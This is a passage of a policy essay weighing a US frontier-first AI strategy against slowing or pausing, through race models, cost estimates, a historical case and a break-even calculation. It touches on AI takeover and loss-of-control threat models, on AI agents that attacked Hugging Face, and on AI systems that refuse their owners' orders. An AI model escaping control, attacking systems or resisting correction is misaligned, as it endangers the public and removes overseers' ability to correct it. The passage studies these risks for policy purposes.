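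Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training.

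Even a real pause of this kind barely delays dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling puts the median delay at two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. The pause still helps security by giving the company six more weeks before there are new weights to steal, and the company loses hardly any of its research lead.

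Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry, so a government that stopped racing China would remove only part of the pressure to hurry unless it also restrained its own companies.

### A game in which both sides can lose

In the basic prisoner's dilemma, nothing is worse than holding back while the rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a game that adds a worse outcome. Two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A country can win safely, lose safely or suffer a catastrophe that ruins both. Four quantities determine the better choice:

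- the capability gap, Δ: how far ahead the leading country is
- the winner's advantage, W: from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C: how bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W
- technological uncertainty, σ: how much luck affects who wins

There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winning country raced and none if it paused. But racing makes a country faster, which improves its chance of beating one that pauses.

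Suppose the two countries are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and can expect 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 / 0.1)) = 0.82

When it wins, it does so safely 85% of the time, so it can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 C) = 0.69 − 0.12 C

Pausing is better if this is below 0.5, which requires C to be above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9. In that case, pausing cuts a country's own chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win.

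These thresholds are easier to judge by comparing defeat with catastrophe, measuring each by how much worse it is than a safe win. A government that considers defeat more than 39% as bad as catastrophe should race whatever its rival does. If it considers defeat less than 10% as bad, it should pause whatever its rival does. A government between those thresholds should do what its rival does.

The game has four possible situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

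- Preemption: both countries race. For level countries, this happens when C is below 1.6.
- Trust: this is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to match the other. Here C is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- Safe Harmony: both pause, because C is above 8.9.
- Subversion: the leader pauses and the follower races. This needs a large capability gap. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader is confident enough to be careful, but the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing.

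Pausing becomes more attractive when winning is worth less. If W is 0.7, the thresholds for level countries fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubts that a lead gives lasting dominance are therefore also reasons for caution about control.

The 15% is much less certain than the arithmetic. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, noting that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The surveys were about advanced AI in general. The game depends on how much riskier a hurried programme is than a careful one, which nobody has measured. The incidents of 2026 show that control can fail, but they don't provide a percentage either.

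The figure also has two roles in the game, because a country that takes more risk gains more speed. The table gives the value of C above which a level country should pause. The middle columns follow the game as Roussel and colleagues built it, and the last two keep the speed gain at its original size.

| Risk from racing | Rival pauses | Rival races | Rival pauses, fixed speed gain | Rival races, fixed speed gain |
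| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the original game, a more dangerous race makes a country less willing to pause alone, because it would fall further behind a reckless rival. But if the speed gained by cutting corners is fixed, more danger always favours pausing. Whether danger favours pausing therefore depends on how much speed a country gains by cutting corners. Lifland's estimate of two to three days suggests that some precautions cause very little delay.

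The choice between racing and pausing is also too simple, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Governments can keep developing AI while taking more care. If the game had a middle course with a 5% risk and a third of the speed gain, level countries with C at 3 would have another stable outcome, in which both took the middle course and neither would gain by changing course alone. Each could expect 0.325, which is less than the 0.5 each would get if both paused, but better than a mutual race, which would be worth slightly below zero. Countries that can't agree to pause may therefore still be able to agree to slow down.

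Other assumptions make pausing look better than it should. In the game, a careful project carries no risk, and somebody always builds superintelligence eventually, so a pause never deprives the world of the technology's benefits. If a careful project still carried a 5% risk and racing brought the same speed gain, the threshold with a pausing rival would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. The game also ends when one country succeeds. In reality, the loser might build its own uncontrolled system a year later, so a safe win would protect people only if the winner could prevent that.

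Roussel and colleagues think governments may be closer to wanting a moratorium than most people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and the creation of AI safety institutes. But Trump has since revoked Biden's AI rules, so the trend looks less steady in Washington than they suggest.

### When winning could help safety

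Supporters of racing argue that a large lead buys time for safety work, and the game partly supports this. If its rival is racing, a country that is level with that rival should pause only if C is above 8.9, but the threshold falls to 1.4 for the leader with an 88% chance of winning.

The argument holds if the lead is longer than the safety work takes and the leader uses the lead to do that work. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so the lead might cover much of the time needed. But Lifland expects getting the risk very low to take many years, far longer than the American lead. Automated researchers might do years of safety work in months, but only if people could already trust them.

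A government also can't count the same nine-month lead as both its safety margin and its route to dominance. If the country stops improving its models for six months to work on safety, its lead shrinks to three months.

The argument that safety research needs frontier models was stronger a few years ago. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight, so for now the argument supports slowing down to study them. It would again favour moving on to more advanced models if researchers had learned most of what they could from today's, or if the next generation failed in ways that studying today's can't reveal. Researchers also need only access to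 a frontier model, not ownership of the first one. Britain's AISI, for example, tests American models without building its own.

The hardest reply to dismiss is that a less careful rival would be worse. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with invented numbers: things go well 80% of the time if a careful developer builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% of the time if anyone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone is a bad bet if someone else is certain to build it soon. Stopping is the better bet if there is less than an even chance that a careless rival gets there before researchers learn to build it safely, because the expected risk is then less than half of 40%, which is below the 20% risk of building quickly.

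The argument also requires the rival to be more reckless. Chinese models have had weaker safeguards against misuse, which supports that premise. But the Communist Party has strong reasons to fear a system it can't control, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

### Leading and slowing down at once

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI and also to slow its development. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. He compared a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In September he also proposed a plan for pacing AI development. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments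 would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

By late November, Amodei had not changed his mind about leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing was still "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also proposed a law to slow development, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself.

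Waiting periods seem to postpone automation much more than the training delay does. According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, a 60-to-90-day rule starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

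Amodei reconciles his two aims by arguing that democracies can slow down, but only by as much time as American companies lead Chinese ones (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Chip controls lengthen that lead, giving democracies more time to slow down. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because estimates of the lead range from about four months to more than a year. A government that trusts the highest estimate could slow down too much and fall behind.

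The controls also make it harder to coordinate with Beijing, which was hostile to the September essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). American supporters of racing have the opposite objection. The title of Leavy's (2026) article calls the plan a gift to China. If only Anthropic slowed down, the main winner might be another American company, so it matters that leaders of OpenAI and other companies made commitments too (Atlantic Council, 2026, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*).

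Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last and how it would become military domination. A government should answer these questions before it decides how much safety to trade for speed.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating China's AI as an obedient tool of the state. The charge is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei considers both that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems and that they might keep control and use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough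 to outweigh every other kind of national strength.

Amodei says good choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic, by staying at the front to set a good example, also encourages others to race to superintelligence.

Lifland proposes that America pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. America would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback is close to Amodei's rule, so the two disagree mainly about whether to try a pause first. America would lose some of its lead if it paused and the talks failed. But if Lifland is right that safety will take many years, no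 plausible American lead would be long enough, and only an agreement could provide the time.

### Who would hold the power at home

Even if control worked perfectly, some group of people would still give the orders. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to carry out a crime. Amodei argues that a fully automated drone army could remove that check, because trained people are more likely than machines to object to an unlawful order. AI could also infer the private details of every citizen's life from widely available data. Amodei worries about companies too, citing the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full charge of such capable AI.

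A frontier-first strategy makes this problem worse in some ways. To keep weights and methods from foreign spies, a state limits how many people know what its best system can do, and that may exclude legislators, judges and journalists. If it also concentrates chips in one project, fewer people have to agree before someone can misuse the system. Several competing laboratories would spread power more widely, but would also give spies more targets and create more chances for an accident.

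Better control of AI wouldn't remove the risk of a coup, because a system that obeys every instruction from its owner would be very useful to someone planning one. Developers could train the system to refuse unlawful orders, but then they would have to trust its judgement about what is lawful. If that judgement is wrong, a system that can refuse its owners is harder to correct.

Amodei suggests that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, perhaps through a legal panel with an off switch, and that the government be barred from using fully autonomous weapons against its own people. He also suggests giving anyone facing adverse government action access to AI as capable as the government's. The off switch would leave the decision with people, but the panel could use it only if it learned of an abuse in time, and secrecy makes that less likely. For companies, he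 recommends more separation of power than is usual and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example, though as Anthropic's chief executive he is not a neutral judge of it.

Allied countries also have a stake in these checks. If Britain or Japan relies on an American superintelligence, it has to trust every future American government as well as the present one. The checks would have to be in place before the superintelligence is, because anyone who already controlled one would have little reason to accept them.

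## What the strategy costs if superintelligence is not near

Suppose AI keeps improving without an intelligence explosion, and nobody has built a superintelligence by 2045. Models prove theorems and write most of the world's software, but they still fail at some work that a competent person finds easy, and hospitals, builders and tax offices take years to reorganise around them. A government that put frontier AI first in 2027 would have given up other goals for almost twenty years in pursuit of a superintelligence that still did not exist.

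If superintelligence is not near, the government's strategy would be responsible for only some of the losses. Private investors were already funding most of America's bet on frontier AI, and some of them would lose money whatever Washington did. The losses caused by the strategy would come from the public money spent, frontier AI's priority access to power and chips, the closed markets, the postponed rules, and any private investment that went ahead only because the government had promised support.

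### Slower adoption

The largest loss would probably be the hardest to see, because it would consist of improvements that firms and public services never made. The main historical reason to worry about this loss comes from *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding presented to the US Senate's intelligence committee in 2023. He distinguishes a country's capacity to produce breakthroughs first from its capacity to spread inventions through its economy. A general-purpose technology such as electricity is useful in almost every industry, but each industry has to redesign its work and train people before it gains much. Ding argues that the countries that adopt such technologies most widely grow fastest in the long run, whoever invented them, and that this growth has been central to the rise and fall of great powers.

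One of his cases is the late nineteenth century. German companies led in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time. America was better at spreading machine tools, which cut and shape metal, and its factories used them to mass-produce interchangeable parts. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, American income per head was about 23% below Britain's in 1870 and about 8% above it in 1913. Germany also grew quickly, but its income per head fell from about three quarters of America's to just over two thirds.

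These figures fit Ding's argument but don't prove it. America also had plentiful land and coal and a huge home market, and Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that leading the most advanced industry is enough.

Ding also compared present-day countries by splitting a global innovation index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to America's 11.9, but on diffusion China averaged 47.2 and America 26.9. He calls this China's "diffusion deficit" and compares it with that of the Soviet Union, whose impressive science led outsiders to overestimate its technological strength. A frontier-first strategy could give America the same weakness. But Ding limits his argument to economic competition and accepts that being first may matter more for military power and control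 of supply chains.

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) draws similar conclusions for American policy. Michael Horowitz, who doubts that AGI will arrive in a single jump, and Lauren Kahn want Washington to train civil servants to use AI, modernise the government's computers and data, and spend billions of dollars buying AI systems, especially for the Pentagon. They think a bureaucracy that used AI well would also show private firms how to do it and make trying it look less risky. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) also rejects a sprint to AGI and sets out a national strategy for a "diffusion marathon".

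The two strategies need different people. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that someone who invents a new model architecture is unlikely to want to install AI at a midsize engineering company in Alabama. Top researchers often earn millions of dollars a year. A government that uses its money and visas to attract more of them gets better models but not the technicians and managers who put those models to work.

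Some of what Horowitz and Kahn wrote about AI in 2025 is now out of date. They listed "shallow reasoning" among the weaknesses that had persisted in the best models since 2022, a claim that is no longer credible after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. They took GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a sign of ordinary progress, but Epoch AI has since found strong evidence that progress had accelerated. They considered imminent superintelligence unlikely, but a government can no longer treat that as settled. Their complaints about memory and continual learning have held up better. Ding's evidence is also out of date. In 2023 he thought Chinese language models were years behind, and most estimates now put the gap at under a year.

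The case for adoption holds even if the models are very capable. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for its mistakes and change how its doctors work. The better the model gets, the more patients lose while the hospital delays. But the argument assumes there is enough time for adoption to matter. If an intelligence explosion were only three years away, the hospital's new procedures might matter little compared with the lead in AI research, as Sytsma's simulations suggest.

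Adoption was slow when Horowitz and Kahn wrote. They cite estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilots never reach production, usually because the AI doesn't fit the firm's systems or the problem it needs to solve. Those figures describe older models, but the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that most firms have still gained little from AI.

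Suppose, as a rough illustration, that widespread adoption of AI would add one percentage point a year to American growth, but neglect cuts that to half a point. After ten years, national income would be almost 5% lower than it could have been, or about $1.5 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Companies adopt AI without being told to, so the government would be responsible for only part of the shortfall. Even a tenth of it would be $150 billion a year, a loss shared by workers, customers and taxpayers.

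### Borrowed money

If superintelligence arrives late, anyone who borrowed in expectation of it will have a serious problem. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the scale of AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. According to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the cloud companies would pay for much of their AI infrastructure from their own earnings, but about half of the money would come from outside, mostly as debt.

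The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported. In circular financing, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. A data-centre company then borrows to house the chips, and its lenders rely on the AI company's promise to pay rent. If the AI company earns less than expected, the chip maker loses a customer and an investment, and the data-centre company may default. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) puts the potential exposure of the big AI infrastructure companies at more than $4 trillion. Potential exposure is much larger than expected losses, but it gives an idea of how far trouble could spread.

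Anthropic's ability to meet its spending commitments depends heavily on revenue growth. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, 47% more than in the second. Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in $895 billion if its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, but less than two if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter. It could meet its commitments without superintelligence, but it would need customers to want much more AI soon.

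The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, listed delayed profits among the dangers of AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He also said that this investment was helping Britain's economy hold up better than expected. The boom can still do harm later if it ends suddenly.

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software. That figure exaggerates the economy's dependence on AI investment. America imports much of the equipment, and imports add nothing to national output. Without the boom, some of the money and workers would have gone into other things. A collapse in AI investment could still cause a recession, partly because so many households own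 technology shares.

Shareholders would bear the first losses, followed by lenders, including pension funds and insurers. Under a balanced strategy the losses might stop there, but a frontier-first government would probably end up paying too. It would have signed long contracts with AI companies and called their success vital to national survival, so it would find it hard to let one fail. Lenders would know this and lend more freely, which would make the eventual rescue larger. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) adds that a provider that became too big to fail could weaken the government's power to protect national security, because officials would hesitate to punish a company they couldn't do without.

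### Electricity and chips

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is enough for electric furnaces to melt roughly 17 million tonnes of scrap steel, about a fifth of America's annual steel output. Few regions will have to choose so directly between data centres and steelmaking, but the electricity must be either newly generated or diverted from other users. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

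Technology companies pay for their own data centres, but other customers share the cost of the grid. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is high. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres, including some not yet built. That comes to about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. If the expected demand never appears, households may also have to keep paying for power lines built to serve it.

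Voters have noticed these costs. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reports that New York State imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres in July 2026. It predicts that the centres will still be built if the economics stay good, but later and at greater cost. A frontier-first government would be tempted to override such objections. That might save a year, but it would leave local people with the bills and a grievance against AI in general.

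Chips have other uses too. In December 2025 the memory maker Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial-brand memory to consumers to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets, chiefly AI data centres. Market demand drove that shift, and buyers of home computers paid more. A government order giving AI priority would go further, because a hospital or carmaker couldn't get chips sooner by offering a higher price.

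China generates more than twice as much electricity as America, according to CSIS, so it could support a frontier project with much less harm to its other industries. In America, the strategy would do more damage to other industries because power is already tight.

### Lost customers and partners

Chip controls cost American companies sales. When Washington began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. Shareholders bore that loss. Research may also suffer, since sales in China help fund the next generation of chips.

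Whether it is worth giving up the Chinese chip market to slow China's progress depends heavily on timing. If superintelligence were two years away, keeping China a few more months behind could matter enormously, and China wouldn't have time to replace the chips it could no longer buy. If it were twenty years away, those months would matter less, and China would have much longer to build its own chip industry, selling to customers that US controls had driven to it. A military case would remain for controls on particular chips, but the case for giving up the whole market would be much weaker.

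Dealing with friendly countries is harder because, according to CNAS, Washington has to keep most advanced compute at home while encouraging partners to build their AI on American infrastructure. Keeping more compute at home leaves less to sell to them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of exporting cheap, adequate technology and gaining influence over standards and data in return. Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage since that report came out in May, but this makes no difference to a country that Washington refuses to supply, because it has no American offer to compare.

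A complete break would also hurt American companies. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service, and a growing number of American companies rely on Chinese open-weight models. CNAS recommends limiting Chinese firms' access to the American market where the risks justify it. This approach might bar Chinese models from power stations but would still allow ordinary chatbots.

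Secrecy also does harm, because a laboratory that cuts itself off from foreign colleagues to protect its own ideas will learn fewer of theirs. Nobody can measure the value of papers that researchers don't publish, but Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. That figure is an average across many countries and is presumably lower for America, which invents more than most.

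### Postponed rules and safety work

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Transformer argues that talk of a race has pushed aside serious debate about governing AI in both the United States and China. Ding, who wanted "sensible guardrails", told senators in 2023 that American regulation would not let China race ahead. He based this partly on China's lag in AI, which has since shrunk, so the claim should be made more cautiously today. But a rule about medical chatbots would hardly slow the training of new models.

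If AI stays powerful but uneven, its most common harms will come from fraud, hacking, bad advice and systems that fail in ways their buyers didn't foresee, rather than from a superintelligence escaping control. The victims will mostly be customers and the public. CNAS expects businesses and governments to demand safer products than consumers do, because consumers often can't tell how safe a product is and some of the harm falls on people who didn't buy it. Competition alone is therefore unlikely to make consumer products safe enough.

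Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats safety as a source of national strength. He proposes judging countries by their gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. With invented numbers, a country that gains 100 from AI and loses 30 to accidents does worse than one that gains 85 and loses 5. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because small faults combine in ways nobody predicted. If Perrow is right, good testing won't prevent every failure, so a country that can recover quickly has an advantage.

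Postponing rules can also slow adoption. CNAS cites a poll in which 57% of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. People who distrust AI are less likely to let it read their medical records or to accept a data centre nearby. The writers Jordan Schneider and Matthew Mittelsteadt want light regulation so that AI can spread, but in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* they still urged the government to invest in safety because they worried that a backlash from frightened voters would otherwise lead to worse rules later.

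Legislators' neglect is easier to reverse than some of the strategy's other harms. If superintelligence is far off, they have years to correct it, and rules written in 2032 might be better because everyone would know more about what goes wrong. But companies build products and lobbies around existing rules, which makes those rules harder to change, and later rules wouldn't undo the harm AI did to people in the meantime.

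### What would keep its value

Supporters of the strategy can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the country would still own most of what it had built, even if superintelligence never came.

A $50 billion data centre might consist of $30 billion of chips that last five years and $20 billion of buildings and power equipment that last twenty. If their value fell evenly over those lifetimes, after three years the chips would be worth $12 billion and the rest $17 billion, together 58% of the original investment. This estimate is optimistic because a collapse in demand would cut the price of used chips, although the owner would have had three years' use of them. Investors in fibre-optic cable lost fortunes around 2001, but the cables stayed in the ground and made the next decade's internet cheaper. A finance minister can take some comfort from such benefits to society, even though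 they don't compensate investors such as pension funds for their losses.

Power plants last longest and can serve anyone within reach of the grid, and skilled people can change jobs. Horowitz and Kahn concede that some of the best policies for spreading AI, such as investment in power and the CHIPS Act (a 2022 law that subsidises American chip making and research), would also bring more advanced systems sooner. The strategy wastes most where it pays for things with a single use, such as a secret training run, or destroys things that are slow to rebuild, such as an ally's trust.

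Better frontier models also help adoption. Suppose an office job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the job correctly only about 60% of the time, so a firm would need someone to check everything. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and the firm might check only the important cases. Small gains at the frontier can therefore make a product usable. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* argues that America needs both a supply of advanced AI and enough demand from the rest of the economy to turn it into lasting benefits.

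That reply is a reason to have good models, but not to sacrifice everything else to have them first. A firm that gets a reliable model six months after a foreign competitor loses six months, but it may lose several years if its staff don't know how to use the model.

Supporters can also question whether China is ahead in adoption at all. CSIS compares three surveys that disagree about it:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
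| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys measured different things, and all three are old by the standards of AI. Even Microsoft's figures imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in America, because China has so many more people. China clearly leads in factory robots, with about two million in 2024 compared with 394,000 in America, though it has many times more factory workers. America leads in cloud computing, which companies need for most uses of AI. CSIS concludes that China's supposed advantage in diffusion is unproven.

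This weakens the warning that America is losing a race to adopt AI, but not Ding's theory. Ding himself thought China was bad at diffusion. If he was right, the US government has less reason to panic about Chinese adoption but just as much reason to care about American adoption.

A policy of adoption does not guarantee good results either. According to CSIS, Chinese subsidies for whole industries encouraged so much competition that total profits in electric vehicles fell by a third between 2017 and 2024. A state can also waste money installing AI in factories that don't need it. But such mistakes tend to be smaller and easier to notice, because a factory manager can see within a year or two whether a machine is useful.

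### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have bet on a technical route to AI before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project to build machines that could reason with large stores of knowledge. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives the consequences. To run these programs fast enough, they designed special computers with many processors in parallel. They produced five models, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

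The machines worked, but hardly anyone wanted them, because ordinary workstations and Intel's general-purpose chips improved so quickly that they overtook the specialised hardware. Companies also had little use for the software. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) put the economic impact at "probably close to zero" when the main project ended. Bibel thought the impact might become enormous later, but it didn't, and the AI that eventually succeeded uses neural networks that learn from data instead of following rules written by people.

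*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. Taxpayers paid for it, but Japan could easily afford it because the annual budget was less than 1% of what the country's electronics and communications industry spent on research and development. The industry kept making ordinary computers and memory chips, so a wrong guess about logic programming did not cause the rest of the industry to fail.

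Japan also gained from the project. Bibel, who judged it a success overall, credited it with teaching hundreds of young researchers in companies and universities the latest computer science. Japan gave the results to the world free of charge. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics misjudged the project because its aim was basic research for international benefit, not industrial competitiveness. That is a little too generous, since foreign governments took the project as a challenge and, according to the museum's account, it also served a national policy of developing Japan as a technologically advanced nation.

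Other governments' reaction to the Japanese project may have cost more than the project itself. Bibel attributes new research programmes in America, Britain and the rest of Europe directly to the project, and recalls that some people spoke of a technological war. The US government spent $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, more than twice the Japanese budget, and also didn't get the machine intelligence it had hoped for within ten years. Like Japan, it trained people and paid for useful research. But the fear that justified the spending was unfounded, because Japan was never close to taking over the computer industry this way.

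Today's frontier developers are in a stronger position than Japan's researchers were. Their models already have paying customers, and their chips can run many kinds of AI, so a new method wouldn't immediately make them worthless. But, as CSIS warns, the American economy is becoming specialised in an approach that needs high-end chips, giant data centres and ever larger models. Far more money is also at stake, with Anthropic's spending commitments alone more than 2,000 times the Fifth Generation budget, before adjusting for inflation.

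## How confident a government would have to be

A government can adopt a frontier-first strategy without being sure of all six beliefs behind it, just as people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down. But it needs to work out how confident in them it has to be.

American officials face a milder version of this problem when they can't quantify the benefits of a new rule. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, the White House budget office strongly recommends that agencies give a break-even value, which is how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. In Slate, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used the same method to calculate how many terrorist attacks would have to happen to justify the rise in American homeland security spending. A government weighing the frontier-first strategy can likewise ask how likely near-term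 superintelligence would have to be to justify it.

### A break-even calculation

The calculation compares a frontier-first strategy with a balanced one, using seven quantities:

- s: the probability that superintelligence is near, meaning within about ten years
- d: the chance that a lead would then be decisive and lasting
- q: how much the strategy raises the country's chance of winning
- W: how much better winning is than losing
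- r: how much the strategy raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control
- C: how much the country would lose in a catastrophe
- k: the opportunity cost, meaning what the country gives up to pursue the strategy

If superintelligence is near, the strategy brings an expected benefit of dqW and an expected harm of rC. The country pays k either way. Frontier-first is therefore the better choice when

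s(dqW − rC) > k

The break-even probability is

k / (dqW − rC)

If the bracket is zero or negative, no probability is high enough.

All six beliefs affect the result. The belief about timing sets s, while d is set jointly by the beliefs that a lead is decisive and that it lasts longer than rivals need to catch up. W depends on how much it matters who wins, q depends largely on whether a rival is racing, and r depends on how hard the system is to control.

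Suppose W is 100, C is 200, k is 2, d is 0.8, q is 0.2 and r is 0.04. These numbers are invented to show how the beliefs combine. The benefit is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16 and the harm is 0.04 × 200 = 8, which leaves a net gain of 8 if superintelligence is near. Dividing k by that gain gives a break-even probability of 2/8, or 25%.

At that probability, superintelligence is near in 25 out of 100 possible futures. In four of those, the strategy turns a defeat into a decisive and lasting victory. In one, it causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. In the other 95 futures it does neither, and the country still pays for it. The chance of turning defeat into victory is easy to overestimate because each belief behind it sounds fairly likely by itself. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, accuse American security officials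 of a similar mistake, adding probabilities when they should have multiplied them.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar condition by a different route. In their game, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and accelerating makes AGI riskier for both. Against a rival that keeps to the normal pace, accelerating pays if

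(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Here x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates, A and B are the values of coming first and second, and c is the shared harm from the added risk. In the notation above, this is qW > rC, assuming every lead is decisive.

They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, each country earns a return from ordinary AI, which may be lower if the country accelerates. Accelerating can therefore reduce a country's return only in rounds when AGI doesn't arrive. If k likewise counts only when the country doesn't get superintelligence, the break-even probability in the example falls from 25% to 20%.

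### Which beliefs matter most

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Benefit, dqW | Harm, rC | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 8 | 25% |
| Opportunity cost doubles (k = 4) | 16 | 8 | 50% |
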